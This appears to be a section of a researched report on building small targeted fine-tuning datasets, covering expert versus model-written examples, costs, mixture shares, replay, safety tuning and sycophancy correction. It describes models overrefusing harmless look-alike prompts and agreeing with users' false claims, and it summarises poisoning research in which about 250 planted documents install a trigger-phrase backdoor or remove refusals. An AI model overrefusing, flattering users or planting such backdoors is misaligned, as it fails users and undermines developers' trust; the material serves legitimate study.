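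The linguists were five of the researchers, and they wrote no training examples themselves. After each round they trained RoBERTa on the data so far, tested it on HANS and another diagnostic set, and read through the examples for gaps. They also looked for words that gave the label away, using pointwise mutual information,

$$\log\frac{p(w,\ell)}{p(w)\,p(\ell)},$$

which is high when a word $w$ appears with a label $\ell$ more often than chance would produce. Each week they banned another five to seven such words from the labels in question. They also paid bonuses of 5 to 10 cents for meeting a challenge, such as writing a hypothesis that used none of the premise's content words.

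Involving linguists made the data harder and less biased. Over the five weeks, the accuracy of a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI rose from 84 to 87 per cent on the baseline group's examples, stayed at 82 per cent on the second group's and fell from 86 to 84 per cent on the chatroom group's. Models given only the hypotheses also predicted labels less accurately in the two groups with linguists than in the baseline group.

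Parrish and colleagues nevertheless found no clear difference between models trained on the three datasets when they tested them on MNLI examples from other genres, or on a set that crowd workers had written to fool models. After the linguists introduced challenges about word overlap in the fourth week, accuracy rose on the HANS pairs where overlap misleads, but the increase was statistically significant only for a model that had already trained on MNLI. This result is somewhat encouraging for a developer who has one failure to correct.

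With the linguists' time counted at $40 an hour, a baseline example cost $0.378. The weekly revisions raised that cost by 31.2 per cent, and adding the chatroom brought the increase to 58.5 per cent. The chatroom nearly doubled the linguists' hours but had no measurable benefit.

### Writers who try to fool the model

Crowd workers can find some weaknesses without a linguist if they can see the model's answers. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) asked workers to write hypotheses about ten paragraphs. Workers saw a model's prediction after each hypothesis. They earned a bonus if the prediction was wrong and other workers agreed on the right label.

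One group faced a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round on everything the group had written. A second group faced the original model throughout, and a third wrote without seeing any model. Each group completed 20 rounds of 550 hypotheses, and about 7,000 of its 11,000 examples passed the checks.

In a study by Wallace and colleagues, experts wrote only the test data. Eight researchers wrote 1,000 examples about the same paragraphs as the training data, without consulting a model, and the team dropped 21 that crowd workers often answered differently from the researchers. For the first four rounds, the group working without a model produced the best training data. By the twentieth round, training on examples written against the updated model gave 26 per cent fewer errors than training on examples written without a model. The best model's accuracy was 84.4 per cent,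 while people averaged 93.2 per cent.

The advantage also appeared in ALBERT, a language model that the workers had not tried to fool. ALBERT scored 69.1 per cent before training on any of the new data, 83.1 per cent after training on the ordinary examples and 85.8 per cent after training on those written against the updated model. But the advantage did not extend to other texts, as the final models from all three groups scored about the same as the original model on HANS and MNLI.

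Adversarial examples cost about twice as much as ordinary ones, which Wallace and colleagues consider worth the money in a long project. A targeted training set is usually closer in size to the data from their first four rounds, when each group had about 1,500 checked examples and adversarial writing did not help. Trying to fool a model in any way possible also produces examples of many kinds of failure, whereas a targeted set should cover only one.

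### Expert labels for ambiguous cases

Google's advertising division used experts in a different way, asking them only to label existing advertisements. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how they chose which advertisements the experts should see:

1. A language model labels a large pool of advertisements as, for example, clickbait or benign, following a written description.
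2. A program groups the clickbait into clusters of similar advertisements, does the same for the benign ones, and looks for places where the two kinds of cluster overlap.
3. Within each overlap, it picks pairs of advertisements that are close together but have different labels. If there are too many, it favours pairs that cover more of the pool.
4. Experts label these pairs. Some of the labels go into fine-tuning and the rest into testing, and the process starts again with the improved model.

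The pairs resemble contrast pairs, except that nobody writes them and both advertisements may turn out to deserve the same label.

Krause and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often two raters agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. The correction matters when one label is rare. If 95 per cent of advertisements are benign, a model that calls everything benign agrees with the experts 95 per cent of the time, but its kappa is zero.

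Researchers trained two sizes of Gemini Nano on two tasks, using either about 100,000 crowd labels or a small expert-labeled set, which had about 400 fine-tuning examples for the easier task and 250 for the harder one. The table gives each model's agreement with the experts, measured by kappa.

| Model | Task | Crowd labels | Expert labels | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters | Easier | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
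| 1.8 billion parameters | Harder | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 3.25 billion parameters | Easier | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 3.25 billion parameters | Harder | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The larger model learned much more from the expert set, while the smaller one did equally well with either. However, the sets also differed in content. The expert set consisted of ambiguous cases and was about 40 per cent positive, while the crowd set was about 5 per cent positive. To isolate the effect of who labelled the examples, Krause and Chang would have needed to train a model on crowd labels for the same ambiguous advertisements.

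The crowd labels would probably have been worse. On those advertisements, the crowd's kappa with the experts was 0.59 for the easier task and 0.41 for the harder one. Krause and Chang say they need label quality above 0.8 to beat crowdsourced data reliably. But each label is only a choice between two categories, so the experiment doesn't show who should write a whole answer.

### Expert and model answers to the same problems

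One of the closest comparisons between whole answers written by people and by a model comes from competition mathematics. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers to solve 50 problems and write down their thinking in detail. The volunteers were former competitors who had become students, professors and engineers. QwQ-32B-Preview, a model trained to reason at length, solved the same problems. Du and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on each set of solutions and tested it on 256 other problems.

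| Author of the 50 solutions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, first version | 5.5% |
| People, fourth version | 4.5% |
| People, fourth version edited by a model | 7.8% or 10.0%, depending on the instructions |
| QwQ, correct solutions | 19.3% |
| QwQ, solutions with wrong final answers | 21.2% |

The researchers revised the human solutions repeatedly, but none of the revisions helped. The second version had headings such as "Let's try another approach", and the third added simple special cases. The fourth put the steps in the order in which someone might discover them, because people tend to leave out the search when they write up a solution. The human solutions were nearly as long as QwQ's, so length is an unlikely explanation.

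Du and colleagues suspect that the volunteers' differing styles were part of the problem, since 50 examples may be too few to learn from when each author reasons differently. They could have tested this by asking one person to write all 50. The result for wrong answers is more revealing, because if incorrect solutions work as well as correct ones, QwQ's advantage can't have been accuracy, the main thing developers pay experts for. Qwen2.5-32B was learning how to work through problems, which QwQ demonstrated better than people did. The result might be different for a correction that depends on the content of the answer.

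Similar differences appear in easier mathematics. In *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025), a Mistral model scored 44.2 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, after training on the dataset's own solutions, 50.2 per cent after training on reworded versions of them, and 62.0 per cent after training on GPT-4's solutions. The author mattered much less on a test of common sense, where training on the original explanations gave 68.4 per cent and training on GPT-4's gave 70.3 per cent.

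Experts' everyday writing can also be unsuitable as training data. *sudoLLM* (2025) used about 7,300 medical questions from a consultation website, each with a physician's reply and one from ChatGPT. The researchers chose ChatGPT's replies for fine-tuning because the physicians' were informal, contained spelling errors and named specific drugs and doses. They didn't train a model on the physicians' replies for comparison. The physicians had been answering individual patients and had no brief for writing training examples. Even with a brief, knowing the subject may not be enough. Solaiman and Dennison hired a professional writer for PALMS only after their own drafts had given worse results.

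### Expert solutions expanded by the model

In *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) found a way to use an expert's ideas without the expert's style. They first confirmed that fine-tuning directly on expert solutions made a model worse at mathematics. Experts write solutions for other people, so they skip steps with phrases such as "solving with the quadratic formula, we obtain". A model that imitates these solutions skips steps it needs to reach the right answer.

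In one method, a copy of the model reads the expert's solution and writes a fuller one, as if solving the problem unaided. Reasoning models tend to mention the solution they have been shown, so for these models the original proposes each token without seeing the expert's solution. The copy, which has seen it, accepts any token to which it gives a high enough probability and replaces the others. The resulting solution follows the expert's argument but reads like the model's own work.

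The copy already knows where the argument is going, so it may force a calculation to reach the expected result. The training loss is designed to discourage this:

$$\sum_t \left[D\left(M_\theta \,\|\, M_{\text{full}}\right) - \gamma\, D\left(M_\theta \,\|\, M_{\text{results}}\right)\right].$$

$M_\theta$ is the model in training, $M_{\text{full}}$ is a copy given the full solution, and $M_{\text{results}}$ is a copy given only a list of intermediate results. $D$ measures how much two models' next-token probabilities differ, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the second term. Training moves the model towards predictions that follow from the whole argument and away from predictions that jump between results.

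Mendes and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 417 competition problems that it had failed to solve in 32 attempts each, using solutions from contributors to a community website. They also trained two Qwen3 reasoning models on 669 olympiad proofs from the website of Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts rose by up to 31 per cent, and the Qwen3 models matched their earlier performance with about half as many tokens.

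One control supports the case for experts. When Qwen2.5 was given only the final answer and had to write its own explanation, training on those explanations made it worse. The human solutions therefore contained reasoning this model could not supply. Stronger models can now solve competition problems of this kind, but the researchers didn't test whether such a model's solutions would have worked as well as the human ones.

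### Critiques, edits and a few human examples

An expert can also let a model write the examples, then criticise or edit them. For *Baichuan-M1* (2025), a Chinese medical model, several models drafted candidate answers, and experts reviewed and refined them for safety and accuracy.

Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, tested a quicker version at Microsoft. They showed finance professionals three model-written answers to a question about a company, asked which was best and how to improve it, and then had a model revise that answer using the comments. Each critique took less than five minutes, and each professional earned $15 for ten critiques. In total, 411 people wrote 3,853 critiques.

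Another 100 professionals then rated versions of the best answers to 50 of the questions, without knowing which was which. The originals averaged 6.87 out of 10, and the versions revised with the critiques averaged 7.33. Versions from a model given only the professionals' preferences between answers averaged 7.29, so the written comments added little on average. Many of the comments were short, and about a tenth of the suggestions for improvement were blank. Nobody trained a model on the revised answers, so the result concerns only the quality of the data.

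*Actionable Feedback* (2026) includes training on edited summaries of hospital stays. A language model made the edits, following patterns in how clinicians revise drafts. Fine-tuning on the edited summaries brought the model's drafts closer to clinicians' own, but also led the model to add claims the patient's record did not support.

Clinicians' expertise, though valuable on the ward, caused the problem by introducing information the model didn't have. For example, a clinician may add a recent laboratory result that wasn't in the model's prompt, and a model trained on that edit learns to state laboratory results it hasn't seen. Removing such edits, along with those that reflected personal preference, preserved much of the improvement and largely prevented the unsupported claims.

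A third arrangement adds a few human-written examples to a mostly synthetic dataset. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) replaced human-written examples with ones generated by GPT-3.5 in eight datasets for fact-checking and answering questions about a text. Replacing up to 90 per cent usually lowered performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10 per cent lowered it much more. Models trained on 5,000 examples did better when people had written 125 of them than when all were synthetic. The experiment did not compare specialists with other human writers.

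Ashok and May fitted the curve $y = a_0 + a_1\log x$ to the performance $y$ of models trained on $x$ synthetic examples. They then added 200 human examples and calculated how many more synthetic ones would have produced the same gain. The median was about 6,000 for ROPES, a reading test, but only 237 for FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. The estimates vary so much partly because the curve flattens, so a small difference in performance corresponds to a large difference in $x$.

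Banerjee and colleagues found no such benefit from mixing human and model-made preferences. They spent $13,000 on each mixture, 95 to 99 per cent of it on human data. Llama-3.1-8B's summaries beat reference summaries in 52 to 56 per cent of comparisons after training on the mixtures, 59 per cent with human data alone, and 72 per cent with synthetic data alone, which cost much less. Ashok and May studied written examples rather than preferences, and they kept the number of examples fixed, whereas Banerjee and colleagues kept the budget fixed. A human example can be more useful than a synthetic one but not worth its higher price.

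### Current pay

Advertised pay for this work varies widely. On 5 December 2026, the job board AITraining.jobs gave a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 rates and a typical range of $35 to $150 on its page *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*. Pay also differs greatly between employers. For work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, the same board's *The AI Training Rate Card* listed a median of $24 an hour at one company and $300 at another. In October, the trade publication PYMNTS reported in *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour.

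The price of an example also depends on how long it takes to write. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 followed a worker called Katya in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). An advertisement for copywriting work at $45 an hour or more led her to Mercor, a company that sells training data. She didn't apply, but the company later invited her to, and she joined several hundred people on one of its projects. They spent several hours on each task, inventing questions for a chatbot, writing ideal answers and listing detailed criteria for grading them.

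At three hours per task, an example would cost $150 at the median rate and $1,200 at the attorneys' rate, before any fee for the company that hires the writers. Mendes and colleagues cite $1,000 or more for a single difficult mathematics problem. A set of 80 answers, the number in PALMS, would cost $12,000 at the median rate and $96,000 at the attorneys' rate. A large developer could afford either, but 10,000 examples at the attorneys' rate would cost $12 million. High rates are easiest to justify when a few dozen examples are enough.

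Katya's managers did not tell her whose model she was helping to train or what the project was for. Someone in her position can write an excellent answer, but can't check whether the model already gives it or choose a contrasting prompt that isolates the failure. Developers who don't tell specialists what the model gets wrong are therefore paying specialist rates for general training data.

### When a specialist is worth the price

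Specialists are worth paying for when they catch errors that other people miss. Crowd workers' labels for Google's ambiguous advertisements show how often this can happen, even when labelers only have to choose between two categories.

Specialists also disagree with one another. Ling and colleagues chose the 50 questions on which the first group of professionals had agreed most, yet the second group was essentially split over the best version for 28 of them. OpenAI's clinicians also had difficulty agreeing on answers about mental health. If only one specialist writes the answer to such a question, the model learns that person's opinion as though it were settled.

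If one person writes all the examples, a model may learn that person's stylistic habits along with the correction. Using several writers avoids this but may produce the unevenness that Du and colleagues blamed for their poor results. One solution is to have a model or an editor make the wording consistent after the specialists have settled the content, as long as someone checks that the meaning hasn't changed.

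The mile examples don't need a specialist, but examples involving a false claim about a medicine may. If a user mentions a maximum daily dose in passing, the writer has to know whether the figure is wrong for everyone or correct for some patients. A pharmacist could check that in a few minutes, and a lower-paid writer could write the rest of the answer.

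## Mixing the examples in, and how small their share can be

A developer with 500 finished examples can mix them into a large training run with everything else the model is learning, or use them in a separate short run at the end. Either way, the developer has to choose their share of the training mixture. If the share is too small, the failure may remain, and if it is too large, the model may overcorrect, applying the new behaviour in cases where the old one was right.

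### Counting the share

The share can mean a fraction of the examples or a fraction of the tokens, and the two can differ a lot. With $n_t$ targeted examples of average length $L_t$ and $n_g$ general examples of average length $L_g$, the share in tokens is

$$s = \frac{n_t L_t}{n_t L_t + n_g L_g}.$$

Fine-tuning usually computes the loss only on the answers, so $L$ should be the length of the answers. Suppose a developer adds 500 targeted examples, with answers averaging 300 tokens, to 20,000 general examples with answers averaging 60. The targeted examples make up 2.4 per cent of the examples but 11 per cent of the answer tokens.

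Short corrections have the opposite effect. If the 500 answers average 25 tokens, like the mile correction, and the general answers average 300, the targeted share is still 2.4 per cent of the examples but only 0.2 per cent of the tokens. The examples that taught Reflection AI's Beam to abstain also had a far smaller share by tokens than by count.

Whether to measure the targeted examples' share in tokens or in examples depends on how the training program averages the loss. If it averages over all the answer tokens in an update, long answers have more influence, so the share of tokens is the better guide. If it averages within each answer first, every answer has the same influence, so the share of examples is better.

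Developers can raise the share by repeating the targeted examples. Including each of the 500 longer examples three times raises their share to 7 per cent of the examples and 27 per cent of the tokens. The model gets more practice on the same 500 prompts but learns nothing new about where the correction stops applying, so repetition can't replace more contrast pairs. Training for three passes over the whole mixture also shows the model each targeted example three times but leaves the share unchanged.

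### One run or a separate final stage

In a mixed run, most examples in each update are general, and they counteract changes that would make ordinary answers worse. A separate final stage can use the targeted examples alone, which is quick and lets a developer correct a finished model without repeating the earlier training. PALMS did this with 40 updates to the largest GPT-3. The risk is that the model forgets older abilities, because the loss in the final stage doesn't measure them and may not rise when the updates damage them.

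*How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) compared these arrangements on LLaMA models with 7 to 33 billion parameters, using three public datasets that covered school mathematics, programming and general conversation. Models had written most of the answers in these datasets. The table shows the results for the largest model.

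| Training order | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three datasets in one run | 56.7% | 18.9% | 6.07 |
| Mathematics and programming, then conversation | 44.2% | 24.4% | 6.43 |
| The same, with 1/256 of the mathematics and programming data added to the last stage | 56.4% | 25.0% | 6.73 |

Training on conversation last lowered the model's mathematics score by 12 points compared with the single run. Adding back 1/256 of the older data recovered nearly all of the loss, though in the 7-billion-parameter model it recovered about 60 per cent. Adding back a quarter of the older data or more made conversation worse.

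Mixing earlier data into a later training stage is called replay. A developer correcting one failure would replay general data alongside the targeted examples. Developers also use replay to protect particular abilities. Reflection AI added examples with very long inputs to its fine-tuning mixture so that Beam would keep its ability to handle them.

Replay can even improve the new skill, as Kotha and Liang (2026) found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*. They trained models with 150 million parameters on web text and then on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instruction following. Some runs also replayed web text in the second stage. To match these runs, a run without replay would have needed 1.87 times as much instruction data, 1.49 times as much mathematics or 1.09 times as much code. In Llama 3.1 8B, replay improved web navigation learned from human demonstrations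 by up to 4.5 per cent. Replay helped most when the model had seen little of the target material in pretraining.

If a fraction $\rho$ of the updates in a stage use general data, the stage needs $1/(1-\rho)$ times as many updates to cover the same targeted examples. With $\rho = 0.9$, a developer would train on 4,500 general examples along with the 500 targeted ones. This is ten times as much training as using the targeted examples alone, but about a quarter of the run with 20,000 general examples.

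The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, also affects forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models*, a study from May 2026, found that a lower rate reduced forgetting but needed more updates, so halving the rate roughly doubled the training time. With replay, the model could learn at a high rate without forgetting as much. The study therefore treats replay as a way to save time as well as protect older abilities.

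Too many passes over a small dataset can make the model memorise its examples. Kotha and Liang found that after a certain number of passes, the loss on new text of the same kind began to rise, a sign of memorisation. The right number varies with the dataset, so saving the model after each pass and testing every version is safer than choosing a number in advance.

More replay isn't always better either. *GR-SAP* (2026) fine-tuned models on mathematics and mixed in model-generated safety examples to preserve the models' refusals. A share of 10 per cent worked best. Surprisingly, as the share approached 30 per cent, Llama 3's harmful score on one test rose from 0.86 to 8.07 per cent. The researchers suggest that large amounts of generated data add noise.

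### From 100 to 2,000 safety examples

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, measured the effect of the number of examples. They started with 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-3.5 turned each question into an instruction, so that a question about how to break into a house became a request for a step-by-step guide. The answers also came from GPT-3.5 rather than from experts. Most were refusals that gave a reason. The researchers reviewed the answers by hand.

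The researchers added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 of these safety examples to 20,000 general ones from Alpaca, a public collection of model-written instructions and answers. They made up between 0.5 and 9.1 per cent of the mixture. The researchers trained LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Falcon 7B for up to four passes over the data. They adjusted only a small set of added parameters, not the whole model. The three models gave similar results.

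Without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 100 examples made its answers less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000 made them much less harmful, as measured by both a model trained to score harm and OpenAI's moderation tool. Even with 2,000 examples, LLaMA's scores on three standard tests stayed within half a point of the original scores.

LLaMA probably needed so few examples because it could already recognise much of the harm, and the examples only had to teach it to use that judgement. Even without safety training, it usually gave a safe answer when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it complied when told to write in support of the same claim.

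With 2,000 safety examples, the model gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless test prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill weeds. The standard tests had shown no sign of this, so a capability check isn't enough to detect overcorrection. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few of these harmless look-alikes, which form one half of a contrast pair.

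Models trained on the original questions obeyed malicious instructions more often than models trained on the same questions rewritten as instructions. An even mixture of questions and instructions worked about as well as instructions alone. If a developer writes the mile examples only as questions, the model might therefore still accept the false figure when a user writes "Convert my ten-mile route".

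### Why the same number can do more or less harm

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) reused these safety examples to find out which part of the answers caused the overcorrection. They had a larger Llama model rewrite GPT-3.5's answers in three versions: a bare refusal, a refusal followed by reasons, and the reasons alone. For a question about blowing up a house, the reasons alone would explain that this is illegal and could kill people, without an apology or a statement that the model can't help.

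They then mixed 256 to 2,048 examples with 1,024 general ones and trained four small open models. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B properly answered harmless prompts that look dangerous.

| Safety examples | Share of examples | Refusal only | Refusal and reasons | Reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 20% | 48% | 39% | 71% |
| 512 | 33% | 32% | 37% | 75% |
| 1,024 | 50% | 24% | 36% | 71% |
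| 2,048 | 67% | 16% | 35% | 70% |

With 256 examples, the model complied with no more than 6 per cent of harmful requests, whichever version of the examples it had learned from, so more examples could reduce compliance only slightly. Adding more bare refusals mostly made the model refuse more harmless requests. More examples with reasons alone made almost no difference to Llama, but Qwen2.5-7B's proper answers fell from 65 to 54 per cent.

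Reasons that named the requested action worked better still. With 256 examples, they raised Llama's rate of proper answers to 80 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for reasons that used a generic phrase such as "this request". A model can attach a stock apology to any alarming word, but a specific reason has to match what the user is asking for. A developer whose model overcorrects should check the wording of the example answers before reducing the number of examples.

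*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) attributes the overcorrection to the model processing harmful prompts and prompts that only look harmful in similar ways, so that training on the first kind strongly affects its answers to the second. Refusals can also spread to entirely normal prompts. Qwen2.5-1.5B's probability of refusing one rose to about 10 per cent during the early and middle phases of safety training. Stopping the training early could therefore leave a model more cautious than letting it finish.

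Adding harmless look-alikes is a more direct remedy. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tried combining 1,000 to 1,400 safety examples with 600 to 1,400 examples aimed at reducing needless refusals, and got the best balance with 1,200 of each. That ratio happens to match the mile brief's rule of at least one exception for every correction, though the best ratio may differ for other failures.

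Careful selection can also reduce the number of examples needed. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that larger safety sets brought diminishing gains and more needless refusals, and that small, carefully selected sets gave a better balance. *MOSAIC* (2026) automates the choice of mixture. After each round, a language-model agent looks at which kinds of test the model failed and changes the mixture within a fixed total number of tokens. Each round restarts from the same base model, so differences between rounds come from the data rather than earlier training. The resulting mixtures gave a better balance of safety, helpfulness and instruction following than a random mixture.

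### LIMA and its 30 dialogues

Refusing is a simple behaviour to add. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, tried to teach a model to be a general assistant with very little data. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples and gave it no other training after pretraining. Of the 1,000 examples, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, where members of the public had written the answers. The researchers wrote another 200 themselves and took the last 50 from a public collection of language tasks.

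The whole set had about 750,000 tokens. Training ran for 15 passes, but the researchers chose a version saved between the fifth and tenth passes by reading its answers to 50 separate prompts. They couldn't rely on the usual measure, loss on new text, because it rose even as the answers improved.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases. They also preferred LIMA to the same base model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use.

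The 1,000 examples were the entire mixture, so this result doesn't show how small a correction's share can be. A second experiment comes closer to showing that. None of the 1,000 examples was a multi-turn conversation, and LIMA's replies often drifted from what the user wanted in longer exchanges. The researchers wrote 10 dialogues, adapted another 20 from Stack Exchange comments, and trained the model again from the start on all 1,030 examples, of which the dialogues made up 2.9 per cent.

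In ten test conversations, the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2 to 76.1 per cent, and failed replies fell from 15 out of 42 to 1 out of 46. Ten conversations is a small sample, but the drop in failures is too large to dismiss. The model could already hold a conversation to some extent, and training on the dialogues made it much more reliable at doing so.

A smaller group of 13 examples had a less complete effect. Their prompts had harmful or offensive content, and the researchers wrote full or partial refusals with explanations. LIMA gave safe answers to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It did worse when the user didn't state the intent openly. For example, it suggested a medicine and gave dosing advice to a user who wanted to secretly drug a neighbour's noisy dog. Thirteen examples could have covered only a few of the ways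 users disguise harmful requests.

When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times as much Stack Exchange data, the quality of its answers stayed about the same, but a more varied set of prompts improved it. Dong and colleagues found that general conversation improved quickly up to about 1,000 examples and slowly after that, whereas mathematics kept improving as they added data. Small sets seem to work better for changing how a model answers than for teaching it new skills.

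### Wei and colleagues' mixtures against sycophancy

In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment closest to the mile case. They tested Flan-PaLM, a family of Google models, on 2,500 absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest model rejected nearly all the sums when the user gave no opinion. When the user claimed to agree with a sum, the models tended to agree too.

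A program generated the training examples from a template. In each one, a fictional professor agrees or disagrees with a claim and asks whether the model agrees. The claims came from 17 public language datasets, and one example is the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. Some claims were true and some were false, and the professor's opinion was unrelated to their truth, so the professor was sometimes right. The right answer depended only on the claim.

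Before training, the researchers asked each model about the claims without the professor's opinion and removed those it got wrong. The 62-billion-parameter model rejected nearly all the false sums after training with this filter, but behaved erratically when trained without it.

The researchers varied the share of these examples in a mixture with general instruction data. For the larger models, 16 per cent was enough to correct the answers to the false sums, although the training examples contained no mathematics. Higher shares made little difference, except that the results got worse when no general data remained.

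Questions of opinion, such as political ones, needed a larger share of targeted examples. Almost every increase made the models less likely to repeat the user's view, and the biggest improvements came between 66 and 100 per cent. The researchers settled on 83 per cent, or five targeted examples for every general one. At that share, the models matched the user's opinion 4.7 to 10 per cent less often than before. The best share for a narrow error can therefore be much too small for a broader tendency that seems closely related.

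The correction also took little training. Most of the improvement on the sums came within 500 updates. The improvement on questions of opinion took about 1,000 updates, and further training then slowly made the models more sycophantic again. Scores on two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by between −1.6 and +0.6 points. Training on general data alone for the same time changed them by between −3.6 and +0.7 points, so the targeted examples did no detectable harm to these scores.

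The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, got worse and agreed with every false sum. Wei and colleagues think it was too small to judge the claims and had passed the filter partly by guessing. They also didn't test whether the models would accept correct sums, because the models were unreliable on those even before training. A model that disagreed with everything would therefore have scored perfectly on the sums.

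*Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (2025) reports this kind of stubbornness in models that answer questions about images. After ordinary fine-tuning against sycophancy, these models followed users' mistakes less often but also accepted fewer valid corrections.

### When one example is enough

The smallest sets come from experiments that restored a behaviour the model had learned before. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) first damaged several models by fine-tuning them on 100 harmful questions and answers. They then trained each damaged model for ten passes on one example, a request for help bypassing security checks followed by a two-sentence refusal. An algorithm had chosen this example from 256 candidates with answers from Llama 2.

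Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 1.5 per cent of harmful requests. This rose to 95.5 per cent after the damage and fell to zero after the repair. Mistral-7B's rate rose from 23.6 to 98.5 per cent, then fell to 16.4 per cent. The repair worked similarly on GPT-4.1, though OpenAI's fine-tuning service required at least ten examples. Models that had also learned a useful task, such as writing database queries, kept that skill.

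Both open models refused more after the repair than they had originally. That may be an improvement, but they may also now refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. Zhang and colleagues' main measures cover harmful requests and ordinary tasks, but not requests of this kind.

OpenAI found something similar with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad code or bad advice makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuning on a small number of correct answers suppressed the problem, even when the answers came from a different subject. The researchers warn that this doesn't apply to misaligned behaviour in general.

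In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), 40 examples were enough to sharply reduce Qwen2.5-14B's harmful answers. But further training could make the model misaligned again, so a repair this small may not last if later training includes bad data.

These models had already learned to refuse or to give sound answers, and the damage evidently hadn't erased that ability. One example of a refusal can't teach a model which claims are false or when a user is entitled to set the rules. The mile failure falls between these cases, because the model has the fact but may never have learned when to insist on it.

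### Number or share

A developer who doubles the general data must also double the targeted examples if their effect depends on their share of the mixture. If it depends on their number instead, 500 examples remain enough however large the mixture becomes. The strongest evidence that the number matters comes from research on attacks.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues planted documents in pretraining data to teach models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models far more ordinary text. About 250 planted documents were enough at every size, while 100 were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the tokens.

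The number of examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to stop refusing requests that contained a certain phrase. Dong and colleagues found much the same for an ordinary skill. When they kept the amount of mathematics data fixed, changing the amount of conversation data hardly affected the model's performance in mathematics. Programming performance varied more, probably because the conversation data included some programming.

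This exception suggests when the share should matter. Suppose a fraction $c$ of the general examples show the old behaviour in the same kind of situation, and the model can't tell these prompts from the targeted ones. The loss is then lowest when the model gives the corrected answer with probability

$$r = \frac{n_t}{n_t + c\,n_g}.$$

If no general example shows the old behaviour, $c$ is zero and $r$ is 1, no matter how much general data there is. The developer then needs only enough targeted examples for the model to learn the new behaviour. But suppose the answer accepts a user's false claim in 1 per cent of 20,000 general examples. Those 200 examples work against the correction. With 500 targeted examples, $r$ is 71 per cent, and with 100 it is 33 per cent. If the general data grows tenfold, $r$ with 500 targeted examples falls to 20 per cent.

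This calculation ignores the length of the answers and assumes that training runs until the loss stops falling, so the percentages are only illustrative. Still, searching the general data before writing more examples seems worthwhile, because removing the 200 contrary answers might help more than adding several hundred corrections.

The attack results may not carry over to corrections. A phrase chosen for an attack hardly ever appears in ordinary data, so almost nothing in the training contradicts what the model learns about it. False claims, however, appear in ordinary conversations all the time, and models often go along with them. The phrase is also easy to recognise, whereas a model that corrects false claims has to work out whether the user is wrong, joking or inventing a game. In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues made the phrase the only reliable clue by including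 an equal number of harmful questions without it, each followed by a refusal.

When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data, the effect of one attack slowly weakened. A correction added early may weaken in the same way during later training, so developers have reason to test for the failure again at the end.

Contrary examples can be hard to find. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces sycophancy to a large preference dataset where the signal is spread thinly. Researchers had to train on at least 75,000 of its examples to produce the full level of sycophancy, and they could remove more than 70 per cent of the data without reducing that level, so simple filtering would not solve the problem. The result concerns how sycophancy arises rather than how to correct it. An example written to show one behaviour clearly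 should have a stronger effect than one that only hints at it.

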